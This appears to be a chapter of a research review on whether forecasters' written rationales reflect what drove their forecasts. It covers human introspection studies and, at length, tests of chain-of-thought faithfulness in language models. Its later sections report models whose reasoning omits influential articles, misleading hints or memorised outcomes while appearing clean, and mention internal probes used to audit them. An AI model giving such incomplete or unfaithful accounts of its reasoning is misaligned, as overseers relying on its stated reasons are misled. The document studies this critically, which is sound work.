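The answers in those pairs differ mainly in wordiness, whereas the MT-Bench answers also differ in quality. If the longer MT-Bench answers were often the weaker ones, a preference for length could fail to show up in the correlation. Norman and colleagues' result is still encouraging for ordinary use, though they limit it to one set of instructions for comparing pairs.

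*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared language models' marks with human marks on the same essays. On 24,728 essays by American school pupils, each with a single overall mark, length correlated with the human marks at .71 and with those of Llama 3.1 70B at .47. Two collections of essays by learners of English had separate marks for traits such as grammar and organisation. The correlation with length was .37 for people and .39 for the model in one of these collections, and .18 for people and .33 for the model in the other. Length was therefore less strongly correlated with the model's marks than with people's in the first collection, about equally in the second and more strongly in the third. These correlations don't measure bias alone, because pupils who write longer essays often have more to say.

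Formatting had a stronger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When two answers had the same content but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), four of the five models strongly favoured the formatted one, with scores from +.40 to +.76. GPT-4o scored +.10. On a sample of thirty pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

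Persuasive wording can also raise a mark that should depend only on correctness. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 models tested were susceptible to it and often gave inflated scores to wrong solutions to maths problems. But substance counts as well. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a model argued mock legal cases against a copy of itself before a model judge, and only one copy had a summary of the arguments from the original case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though the effect was small.

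### Does a rubric help?

A detailed rubric does not reliably bring a model's marks closer to people's. Kucia and colleagues compared a short prompt that only named the traits with one that contained the full marking guide. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full guide improved agreement with human marks on the school essays from .53 to .60, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. It reduced agreement on the two collections that had separate marks for each trait, from .32 to .24 and from .41 to .39. But in Soumik's tests, combining a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and a second run with the answers in reverse order raised agreement with human choices by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If people themselves prefer longer answers, however, a model can agree with them more without becoming less biased.

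The best evidence of grading without a length bonus comes from exams. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers against a rubric. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as those of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna but earned almost the same average, .875 of full marks against .868. Within a question, longer answers scored higher (correlations of about .6 to .7), which Lin concludes was because they covered more of what the rubric required.

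That result may not carry over to forecasts, because Lin's rubrics usually included the official answer. On twelve of the questions, Lin removed parts of the rubric and had the models grade again. Removing the detailed criteria didn't measurably change how consistently the models graded. When Lin removed the official answer too, consistency fell from .888 to .628 (1 means it doesn't matter which model grades) and the marks rose. The models could still tell good answers from bad on a maths question they could solve themselves, but they were much worse at this where they needed the official answer. Lin doesn't report whether removing the official answer gave longer answers an advantage.

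Someone who grades a forecasting rationale before the outcome is known has no answer key and can't work out the answer as they could in maths. Rationales are also prose, and Lin's graders had the most trouble with essays. Even with a 26-level rubric, they scored the six configurations' essays within 0.04 of one another.

Another possible remedy is to split the rubric into small items. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that give one overall mark from those that score several qualities separately and those made up of yes-or-no items. A yes-or-no item stops a writer from earning credit twice for the same quality, but a longer text can still satisfy more items. Karvetski and colleagues make the same point about their markers. The rated tips were more than twice as long as the rationales in the main collection and contained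 13.5 markers on average, against 10.7. A grader who counted good markers would therefore tend to favour long rationales. The marker score should largely avoid this because its weights come from the accuracy of past forecasts, which was almost unrelated to length.

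## Do people's stated reasons show what drove their judgment?

Sometimes they do. People can report fairly accurately how much weight they gave to factors they were deliberately weighing. They are much worse at noticing influences that don't look like reasons, such as the order in which they saw the options or a number someone mentioned first. Irena and Farid knew they had worked backwards from their forecasts, but a forecaster can also write an unfaithful rationale while sincerely believing it.

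### Reasons that people infer

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain their own behaviour usually don't observe the mental process behind it. They infer a plausible cause from theories they share with everyone around them. Someone who explains why they enjoyed a party by saying "I liked the people at the party" may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties and checked that no enemies were there. Such an explanation can be correct, but only because the general theory happens to fit the case.

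In one of their experiments, interviewers who claimed to be running a consumer survey laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

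In another experiment, closer to forecasting, sixty students estimated how the average student would behave in three psychological experiments. Some first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This example moved their estimates strongly towards it in some cases but not in others, yet these students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree in every case. A forecaster who sees the crowd's 60% forecast before choosing a number may judge its influence just as poorly.

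To test whether people were inferring their reasons, Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then said how much each fact had affected each judgment. The researchers calculated each fact's real effect by comparing readers who saw it with those who didn't. Observers who never saw the file said how such facts would affect their judgments.

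For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at .94 with the real effects, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate (.98). For likability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess would be.

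That evidence is weaker than it looks because each correlation covers only five facts, so it has to reach about .88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The high correlations for intelligence meet that threshold, but we can't conclude from the low ones that the readers knew nothing about their other judgments. Critics who reanalysed the experiment with different statistics found evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

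The standard of comparison is also disputable. An outsider can guess why a driver stopped at a red light, but the driver may still know the reason firsthand. Averages can also hide self-knowledge. If good grades impress one reader and put off another, both may report this correctly, but the average effect and the average report will be close to zero.

A third experiment has a similar weakness. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight cues of this kind, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Hardly anyone mentioned the pairs as a reason, and students instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". But since 10% gave the expected word without the cue, about half of the cued students who gave it would probably have done so anyway, and their stated reasons may be correct.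 The experiment can't show which students the pairs influenced.

### Defending a choice one did not make

A later technique shows individuals giving reasons that cannot be true. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. They used the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that they have received something other than what they chose.

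In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. In some rounds, the experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these rounds, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

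Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 cases (13%). Counting every later sign of detection, they noticed at most 26% of swaps. They didn't notice more often when the two faces were less alike. Some people justified their choice with features of the wrong face that the chosen one lacked. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

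Raters who didn't know which reasons belonged to swapped faces scored them for certainty, detail and emotion. They found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for choices the speaker had never made. This suggests that post-hoc justifications may be hard to spot by their tone. It doesn't show that people also make up reasons for choices they did make.

Later experiments have replicated people's failure to report swaps immediately better than their failure to notice them. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised version with 32 people in Singapore, participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately. But after a general question about problems with the task, 75% of them had reported at least one swap. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found a similar gap between immediate and later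 reports.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice that their choice has been swapped but don't say so. In eight of thirty rounds, a computer replaced the picture a participant had chosen with the other one in the pair, and showed it for five seconds before the participant explained the choice. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. One experiment used colour photographs and the other used faces.

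| Experiment | Swaps reported at once | Swaps reported at once or later |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% | at most 26% |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness*, identification | 19% | 61% |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 60% | 72% |

Ten of the 41 people who saw colour photographs never objected to a swap, but they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. In both experiments, people's pupils widened after swaps even when they said nothing.

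Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they didn't report. That may be too high, because someone who learns about the swaps afterwards can identify them by remembering their original choices. The estimate also combines very different results, since people later identified 83% of the unreported swaps of colour photographs but only 29% of the unreported swaps of faces. A card trick may also fool people more thoroughly than a computer does. In the 2005 experiment, the first general question afterwards led to only one more detection, although some participants may still have been reluctant to accuse the experimenter of cheating.

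If people did notice the swap, choice blindness is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than Johansson and colleagues thought. But the reasons people gave still didn't reflect what drove their choice. Eight of the ten who never objected said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen, not the one they had chosen. They had been asked for reasons and supplied some, much as Tomas did when the form had a box to fill.

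### When people know what they weighed

People do far better when the possible influences are explicit. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers estimated its actual influence from their choices.

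The researchers calculated the correlation between stated and estimated weights separately for each person, so differences between people could not cancel out. The average correlation was .80 in one study of homes and .86 in another. It was .57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. When 147 decision scientists guessed the result for homes, their guesses averaged only .44.

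About half of the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, and they could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. But the average scores without them were still .75 and .82. People were less accurate about their method, meaning whether they had used shortcuts such as giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Only 35% to 47% described their method fully correctly, though guessing would have produced about 17%.

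These reports also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned money for working out the weights, but their correlations were lower than the choosers' by .17 for homes and .25 for films. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out that people drew on other private knowledge, such as memories of past decisions.

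Morris and colleagues' results are compatible with the stocking experiment. The researchers asked about attributes that anyone would accept as reasons, set them out in a labelled table, and told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing. Participants didn't have to detect an influence like position, which the shoppers would have thought absurd. People may know how much they cared about the kitchen without knowing that they favoured whichever home they saw last.

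### What experts say they weigh

Experts' accounts of how they weigh information have only partly matched their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review of studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality-test scores and stockbrokers assessed shares from figures such as earnings. The experts said how much they relied on each cue, and researchers compared their answers with weights calculated from their actual judgments. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all found some agreement too. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a paper on parents' choice of schools, reports that correlations between stated and calculated weights in earlier research typically ranged from .40 to .70.

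Some of that agreement may come from training. Clinicians learn which scores should count, so they could recite sensible weights before seeing a patient. Nisbett and Wilson proposed also asking each stockbroker what weights a neighbouring stockbroker uses. If those answers predict the first stockbroker's own judgments as well as the self-report does, the self-report adds nothing.

The same method could test a forecaster with a long enough record. Suppose Farid says that inflation counts for 50% of his forecasts, unemployment for 40% and the futures market for 10%. A researcher could take sixty of his forecasts and calculate how they varied with each of the three. If the market accounts for nearly all of the variation, he has misdescribed his method. But the market responds to inflation and unemployment, so the researcher would learn most from months when the market and the economic data pointed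 in different directions. Even then, the weights would describe Farid's usual practice and would not show what drove any one forecast.

### What this means for forecasters

Nisbett and Wilson expected self-reports to be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes. Forecasters often work in the opposite conditions. The news offers many respectable reasons for a rate cut, and a forecaster who was swayed by a teammate's number can cite any of them instead. Nisbett and Wilson also expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time. If they were right, a rationale written on the day of the forecast is more likely to be faithful than one reconstructed after the outcome.

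Written calculations show only part of what drove a judgment. A forecaster who used the small model of the central bank can say where the 66% came from, but may know no more about the source of an input, such as the 60% chance of lower inflation, than about the source of any other hunch. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had thought of his uncle's surname, but he couldn't say how he had remembered the surname.

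Having to give reasons can also change the judgment. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' at .55 on average, but at only .11 among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found a similar effect on forecasts. Basketball fans who analysed their reasons before predicting games picked fewer winners than fans told not to. Neither experiment shows that tournament forecasters would do better without rationales, since writing one can prompt a forecaster to look up a fact or find a comparison class.

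If writing reasons changed the students' ratings, those reasons were at least partly faithful, even though they made the ratings worse. Conversely, an unfaithful reason can be a good one. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When they were stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum until they could catch it. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came from picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

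The professor may have been wrong about where the idea came from, but the pendulum worked. A reader can likewise check the facts and logic in Farid's case for a rate cut without knowing how he reached 80%.

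## Do language models' stated reasons show what drove their forecasts?

A language model's stated reasons only partly show what drove its forecast, and a reader can't easily tell from the text which parts do. Models are at least easier to test than people. A researcher can give a model the same question many times, change one piece of information, and compare what it writes, whereas nobody can make Farid forget the futures market and answer the question about the rate cut afresh.

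Many models now produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text can leave out things that influenced the forecast, because the model computes every word, including the final probability, from everything that precedes it. An article in the prompt can therefore affect the probability directly, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

### Changing one piece of evidence

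The usual test is counterfactual. Researchers change one input and compare the model's new output with the original. Suppose a model reads three articles about the central bank and puts the chance of a rate cut at 70%, but gives 55% when a researcher leaves out the article on unemployment. That article raised the forecast by about 15 points. If the model's chain of thought discussed unemployment only when the article was included, it recorded that influence. If the model discussed only inflation both times, its original reasoning left out something that affected the forecast.

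The opposite failure, citing a reason that didn't affect the forecast, is harder to establish. If the reasoning emphasizes unemployment but the forecast stays at 70% when the article about it is removed, unemployment may not have affected the forecast. But the model may also have relied on the unemployment figures and still had them from another article.

Researchers who use multiple-choice questions often add a hint instead of removing evidence. One prompt in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) begins with the claim that a Stanford professor favours an option the model had not chosen without the hint. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's stated reasoning reflects the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who found that such hints systematically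 swayed models' answers, though the models' explanations never mentioned them.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) grades the text of forecasting rationales without changing any input. A language model scores each rationale on five qualities, one of which is how well the reasoning matches the prediction. A high score on that quality shows only that the reasoning fits the forecast, as Irena's and Farid's did. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) openly created this kind of match in an experiment on AI agents that handle security alerts. They discarded any explanation that contradicted the agent's action and, if other agents were going to read it, had the model write a new one that matched.

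### Removing an article

The most direct test on forecasts is in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026), which studied two models that the company Eternis had trained for forecasting. The experiments on articles used the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is small by current standards.

The questions ask for a short answer, such as the name of the court that will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terrorism offence. The prompt usually includes several news articles found by a search. The model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then the probability that the answer is right.

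The researchers used evidence ablation, removing one article at a time for each of 354 questions, which gave 1,303 cases. Because the model's output varies from run to run, they ran each prompt three times with the article and three times without it. They measured the change in the forecast as the difference between the two average probabilities.

They measured the change in the reasoning by comparing texts. One half of the measure was word overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. The other half compared sequences of characters. Two chains of thought for the same prompt already differ by chance, so the researchers subtracted:

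change in reasoning = similarity among the original texts − similarity between the original texts and the texts written without the article

If three original texts resemble one another at 0.40 on average, and resemble the texts written without the article at 0.33, the change is 0.07. If the second figure is 0.41, the change is −0.01, and the removal has left no trace that this measure can pick up. (These numbers are invented.)

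Larger changes in the forecast came with larger changes in the reasoning, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation .215). Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning showed no change, so a reader who had only the text would have missed the article's influence.

### How solid is the 23%?

Several choices could have raised or lowered the figure. With only three runs per prompt, some of the 460 "influential" articles probably weren't influential. If the stated probability varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10, two averages of three runs would differ by more than 0.05 over half the time, even if the article had no effect. A standard deviation of about 0.065 would be enough for chance to produce all 460 cases. Sarfati and colleagues planned to check that the shifts were larger than ordinary variation between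 runs, but they don't report the result.

If an article had no influence on a forecast, a faithful model's reasoning should stay the same when the article is removed. The 23% figure is too high to the extent that it counts such cases.

Other features of the test make the figure too low. When removing an article doesn't affect the reasoning, the measured change will by chance fall slightly above zero about as often as slightly below, and the test counts the cases above zero as changed. On that assumption, as many as about 214 of the influential removals, or 47%, could have left the reasoning untouched. The wording can also change for reasons unrelated to the missing article, since the model may just describe the remaining ones at greater length.

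Word overlap can miss real changes as well. "Inflation will probably fall below 3%" and "inflation will probably not fall below 3%" share nearly every word but support opposite forecasts. The researchers also recorded whether each chain of thought cited the removed article by name or title. Those results would have been more informative, but they report only the similarity measure.

The study also compares only the model's confidence between forecasts, even though the model chooses its own answer each time. If removing an article led the model to name a different court with the same 60% confidence, the study would count the forecast as unchanged.

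The weak correlation of .215 is still meaningful, but it understates the link to the extent that noise affects both measurements. The study is good evidence that an article can move this model's forecast without visibly changing its reasoning, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

A test on more recent general-purpose models supports the same conclusion. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) asked deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra whether 250 clinical trials would finish or stop early. Each model gave a probability and quoted up to five passages from the trial's plan as evidence. Shen then asked again with the quoted passages deleted, and again with random passages of the same number and length deleted instead.

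Deleting the text a model had cited as evidence changed its forecast only 1.4 times as much as deleting random text for the DeepSeek model, and 1.2 times as much for GPT-5.6-terra. For 37% of the trials, the DeepSeek model gave exactly the same probability after all the text it had cited was deleted. The cited text had more effect when the models estimated how many people a trial would enrol, with a ratio between 1.8 and 1.9. Across the two tasks, 16–19% of the models' quotations could not be found in the plan.

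An unchanged probability may mean that the rest of the plan supported the same conclusion, or that the model tends to give round numbers. The forecasts were also only modestly better than chance, so there may have been little in any passage to move them. Shen was comparing the models with Shen's own method, which had a deletion ratio of 2.6 on trial completion. That method adds up weights for concepts in the plan and lists the concepts with the largest weights as its reasons, so its reasons are faithful by design. Still, the finding that quotations were missing doesn't depend on this comparison, and anyone with the plan could have discovered it.

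### Planting a false article

For each of 489 questions, Sarfati and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 write one misleading article, which they added to the real ones. Claude Sonnet then judged whether the forecasting model's reasoning cited the misleading article and whether the reasoning accepted, weighed or rejected it.

| Effect on the forecast | Reasoning mentions the false article | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
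|---|---|---|
| Model adopts the false evidence | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Model resists it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

So the model was usually misled by the article and openly cited it. Of the questions on which the article misled it, the model failed to mention the article in 2.9%. This slightly understates the omissions, because a question counted as a mention if any of its three runs cited the article. Counting the runs separately gives 3.8%.

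The two experiments used different tests and different kinds of articles, so their results don't establish that the model hides the influence of real articles and discloses the influence of false ones. The first test looked for a change in the text as a whole, while a chain of thought passed the second by citing the article. The false article was written to push the forecast somewhere new, so a model that followed it would have difficulty explaining its answer without mentioning the article. Real articles often repeat one another, so a model can leave one out and make the same argument from the rest.

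Openness about the source is less useful than it sounds for deciding whether to believe the forecast. Like Ruth's remark about her brother-in-law, these chains of thought truthfully identified the source, but the source was bad. A reader who checked it would have caught the problem, but one who saw only a forecast with a citation might have found the citation reassuring.

Reasoning doesn't seem to make models more sceptical of bad sources, either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared four models with their reasoning switched on and off. In both settings, the models trusted sources with impossible statistics about as much as sources with valid ones, and reasoning didn't make any of them better at telling the two apart.

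Models vary in how easily they are misled. Shen gave the two models in the clinical-trial study a list of features associated with completion or early termination in past trials, and in a control experiment reversed every association. With the reversed list, the DeepSeek model was 8.1 points less accurate than with no list. GPT-5.6-terra was about as accurate after revising its forecasts with the reversed list as it had been without one (63.7 against 62.9). The 81% "fooled" rate in the Eternis study may therefore reflect the model tested, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained to make the most of the articles it receives, more than language models in general.

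### Answering without reasoning

If a model gives the same forecast when it isn't allowed to reason, the reasoning can't have been essential to that forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with the larger Eternis model, which has 32 billion parameters. They placed an empty block where the reasoning would go, to make the model answer at once, and compared these answers with the ones it gave after reasoning freely. They ran each question ten times each way.

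The forced answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning on 67% of the 302 test questions. The figures were 64% and 56% on two further sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage. Confidence hardly changed. On the test questions, the model's average confidence per question with reasoning and without it had a rank correlation of .90, and neither was systematically higher. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, or about six questions out of 302.

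Randomness probably explains some of the mismatched answers. At the lowest randomness setting the researchers tried, the smaller Eternis model gave its most common answer to a question in only 66% of runs, and the share fell steadily as they raised the setting. When a model's answers vary this much between runs, some will differ from its forced answers even if reasoning contributes nothing.

Reasoning mostly concentrated the model's probability on one answer. Its probabilities were spread over several answers before reasoning, and on two thirds of the questions the leading answer had a larger share afterwards. When the leading answer before reasoning was wrong, the model moved to the right answer only 4% of the time and ended on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually not among the candidates, so the model lacked information that no amount of reasoning would have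 supplied.

For most of these forecasts, the model had settled on an answer before the last paragraph, even where it wrote out arguments for both sides. Its stated reasons can still be true, because it had already processed the articles when it started to write. If falling inflation moved it towards a cut at that stage, a chain of thought that later cites falling inflation gives the true cause. Forced answering shows when the model settled on a forecast, but finding out why requires changing the evidence.

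The two experiments also used different models, so it is a guess that the smaller model's forecasts are fixed as early as the larger one's. Some evidence from inside the smaller model supports this guess.

### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these activations without altering the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on the smaller Eternis model to predict whether its answer would turn out to be right.

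The probes were no better than the model's stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but their probabilities were closer to its actual accuracy. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right only 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and results was 0.093 for the model's own statements and 0.044 for the best probe. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, were already about as good at the ranking. Much of the information in the activations about whether the model would be right was therefore present before it began writing.

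The researchers then tested whether a probe registered the effect of removing or adding an article. Across all 1,792 cases from both experiments, the change in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of .565 with the change in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the forecast moved but the reasoning showed no change, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. The researchers call the probe a lie detector and contrast its .565 with the .215 for the text.

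That comparison favors the probe. The .215 comes from removed articles only, while the .565 also includes the planted ones, and mixing in a different kind of case can by itself raise a correlation. The probe also estimates the chance that the answer is right, as the stated probability is meant to, so the two should move together. A word-overlap score lacks this advantage, because a chain of thought might include a clear reason for the drop in confidence and still get a low score for change.

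Chance differences between runs may also make the probe look better. If the model's reasoning in one run happens to lead it to greater confidence, the probe's output for that run is likely to rise along with the stated probability, whether or not the missing article contributed.

The term "lie detector" also overstates what the method does. Nothing in the study suggests that the model was trying to mislead anyone. To use the probe this way, an auditor has to run the model with and without the article, and comparing the two forecasts already shows the change. The probe confirms that the model's internal state changes too, but it does not identify the article responsible. It is more clearly useful for giving a better-calibrated estimate of how likely the forecast is to be right.

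Four of the six authors work for Goodfire, which develops tools for reading models' internals, and the other two work for Eternis, which makes the forecasting models. Eternis gains little from a finding that its model's reasoning leaves things out, but Goodfire stands to benefit from a finding that probes outperform the text. Goodfire's own AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback, and the authors say they reviewed everything. The removal and planting experiments used versions of the prompts that are not public, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly. Shen's clinical-trial study adds some support, because it found that forecasts from other companies' models depended only loosely on the evidence they cited.

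### Knowledge that the reasoning leaves out

A forecast can also depend on what the model learned in training, which researchers can't remove by editing the prompt. This matters when they ask a model about past events to avoid waiting for new outcomes, and tell it to ignore everything after a certain date.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models can follow an instruction to use only information available before January 2023. The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the end of every model's training data, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 resolved after all the models' training data ended.

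If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both sets. Without it, they did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap.

The reasoning, however, appeared to follow instructions. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the chains of thought on the older questions for any reference to later information. It found none in about 99% of those from the three models trained for reasoning and 98% of those from the other six. People could easily disagree about what counts as a reference, but human judgments on 36 examples matched GPT-4o's 94% of the time.

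The gap in Brier scores between the two sets of questions was still 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others. Asking for reasoning didn't narrow the gaps, which were 0.086 and 0.064 when the models answered directly.

Question difficulty probably explains little of the gap between the models' average Brier scores, which were 0.24 on the newer questions and 0.11 on the older ones. Human forecasters on Metaculus did only slightly worse on the newer questions, scoring 0.243 compared with 0.232 on the older ones in the first two weeks after each question opened.

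A second check compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 against DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23. Knowledge of the outcomes explains this reversal much more naturally than question difficulty does.

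Such reasoning can look ordinary. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that ceasefires within a year are relatively rare and that a rough starting point might be 10–20%. It forecast 4%, and there was no ceasefire. A cautious human could have said 4% for good reasons, so nobody can tell from this text alone whether the model used leaked information about the outcome, and the leak appears only in averages over many questions.

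The leak also does not prove that the models reached their answers first and then made up the reasons, though Li and colleagues lean towards that reading. A model trained on text about the events of 2023 may give more weight to the arguments that turned out to be right, and then base its forecast on them. Its stated reasons would have influenced the forecast, but information about the outcome would have determined which reasons it used. People may do the same when they explain why an election result was inevitable.

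Li and colleagues suggest that training models to reason leads them to produce respectable arguments for answers they have memorized. They didn't test this, and three reasoning models are too few to separate the effect of such training from other differences between models, such as how much they have memorized. Still, when a company demonstrates its forecaster on past events, clean reasoning is no evidence that the system lacked information about the outcomes.

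### When the reasoning does some of the work

In hint experiments, general reasoning models also leave out what influenced them, more often in the visible answer than in the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 openly available reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer it gave the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. The visible answer thus omitted the hint in about two thirds of cases. A client who receives a polished rationale without the chain of thought is in a similar position to a user who sees only that answer.

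A model's failure to mention a hint is a debatable sign that its reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it omits the hint. A remark about a professor might lead a model to look harder at option B, find a good argument for B, and choose B because of that argument. The stated reasoning would then be incomplete but not false. Mentioning the hint is also weak evidence that it drove the answer, since a model may bring it up only at the end to check an answer it reached independently.

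Even if one accepts the argument, an incomplete text can still leave out something the person relying on it needs to know. *Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" because a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

The best evidence that reasoning text can be informative comes from comparing easy questions with hard ones. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice tests: the easier MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, and the harder GPQA-Diamond, which contains multi-step, graduate-level science problems.

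At each point in the chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer by applying a probe to its activations, by cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer, and by having a second language model read the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the first model has already settled on an answer but is writing as if it were undecided. If the two methods' predictions improve at the same pace, the text reflects the model's progress toward its answer.

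On the recall questions, the probe was far ahead of the reader. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe had predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On the science problems, which were harder, the answer emerged gradually in the probe and the text together. The difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science problems, where 0 means they improved in step. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS (0.435 and 0.227), so its text still lagged behind the probe on the science problems.

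Frequent hesitation in the text also gave some indication of real uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden realisation about twice as often per step when the probe was not highly confident throughout (0.045 against 0.020). In a question about the programming language Python, the model first favoured the answer that was right for an older version, then mentioned the difference between versions, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same point. But across many questions, the researchers found no consistent link between the timing of such remarks and the timing of internal changes, so a reader can't rely on them to tell when the model changed its answer.

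Boppana and Sarfati worked on both this paper and the Eternis study, so the two papers are not fully independent. They share a method and an employer. But the earlier paper's finding on hard problems suggests that the text is not always theatre.

Readers can't easily tell which steps in a model's reasoning are useful. *State over Tokens* (2025), a review of the evidence, cites experiments in which people failed to identify which parts of a chain of thought had caused which other parts. It also cites models that learned to produce irrelevant reasoning and still gave accurate answers.

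The Eternis forecasts look more like the recall questions than the science problems, since the model lost so little by skipping the reasoning. The smaller Eternis model was right 86–94% of the time when the answer appeared somewhere in the articles and only 26–33% when it didn't, so much of the task was finding a name in the prompt. That takes no chain of argument, which may explain the small loss.

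Other forecasts take several steps to calculate. The small model of the central bank, for example, multiplies and adds four numbers. A language model that couldn't do this in one step would have to write down intermediate results and read them back, so changing a written number should change the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues did not separate such questions from the rest, so their results don't show whether the written reasoning affects these forecasts more. Where it does, the text would be a good guide to how the model calculated the forecast, but not necessarily to where it got its inputs.

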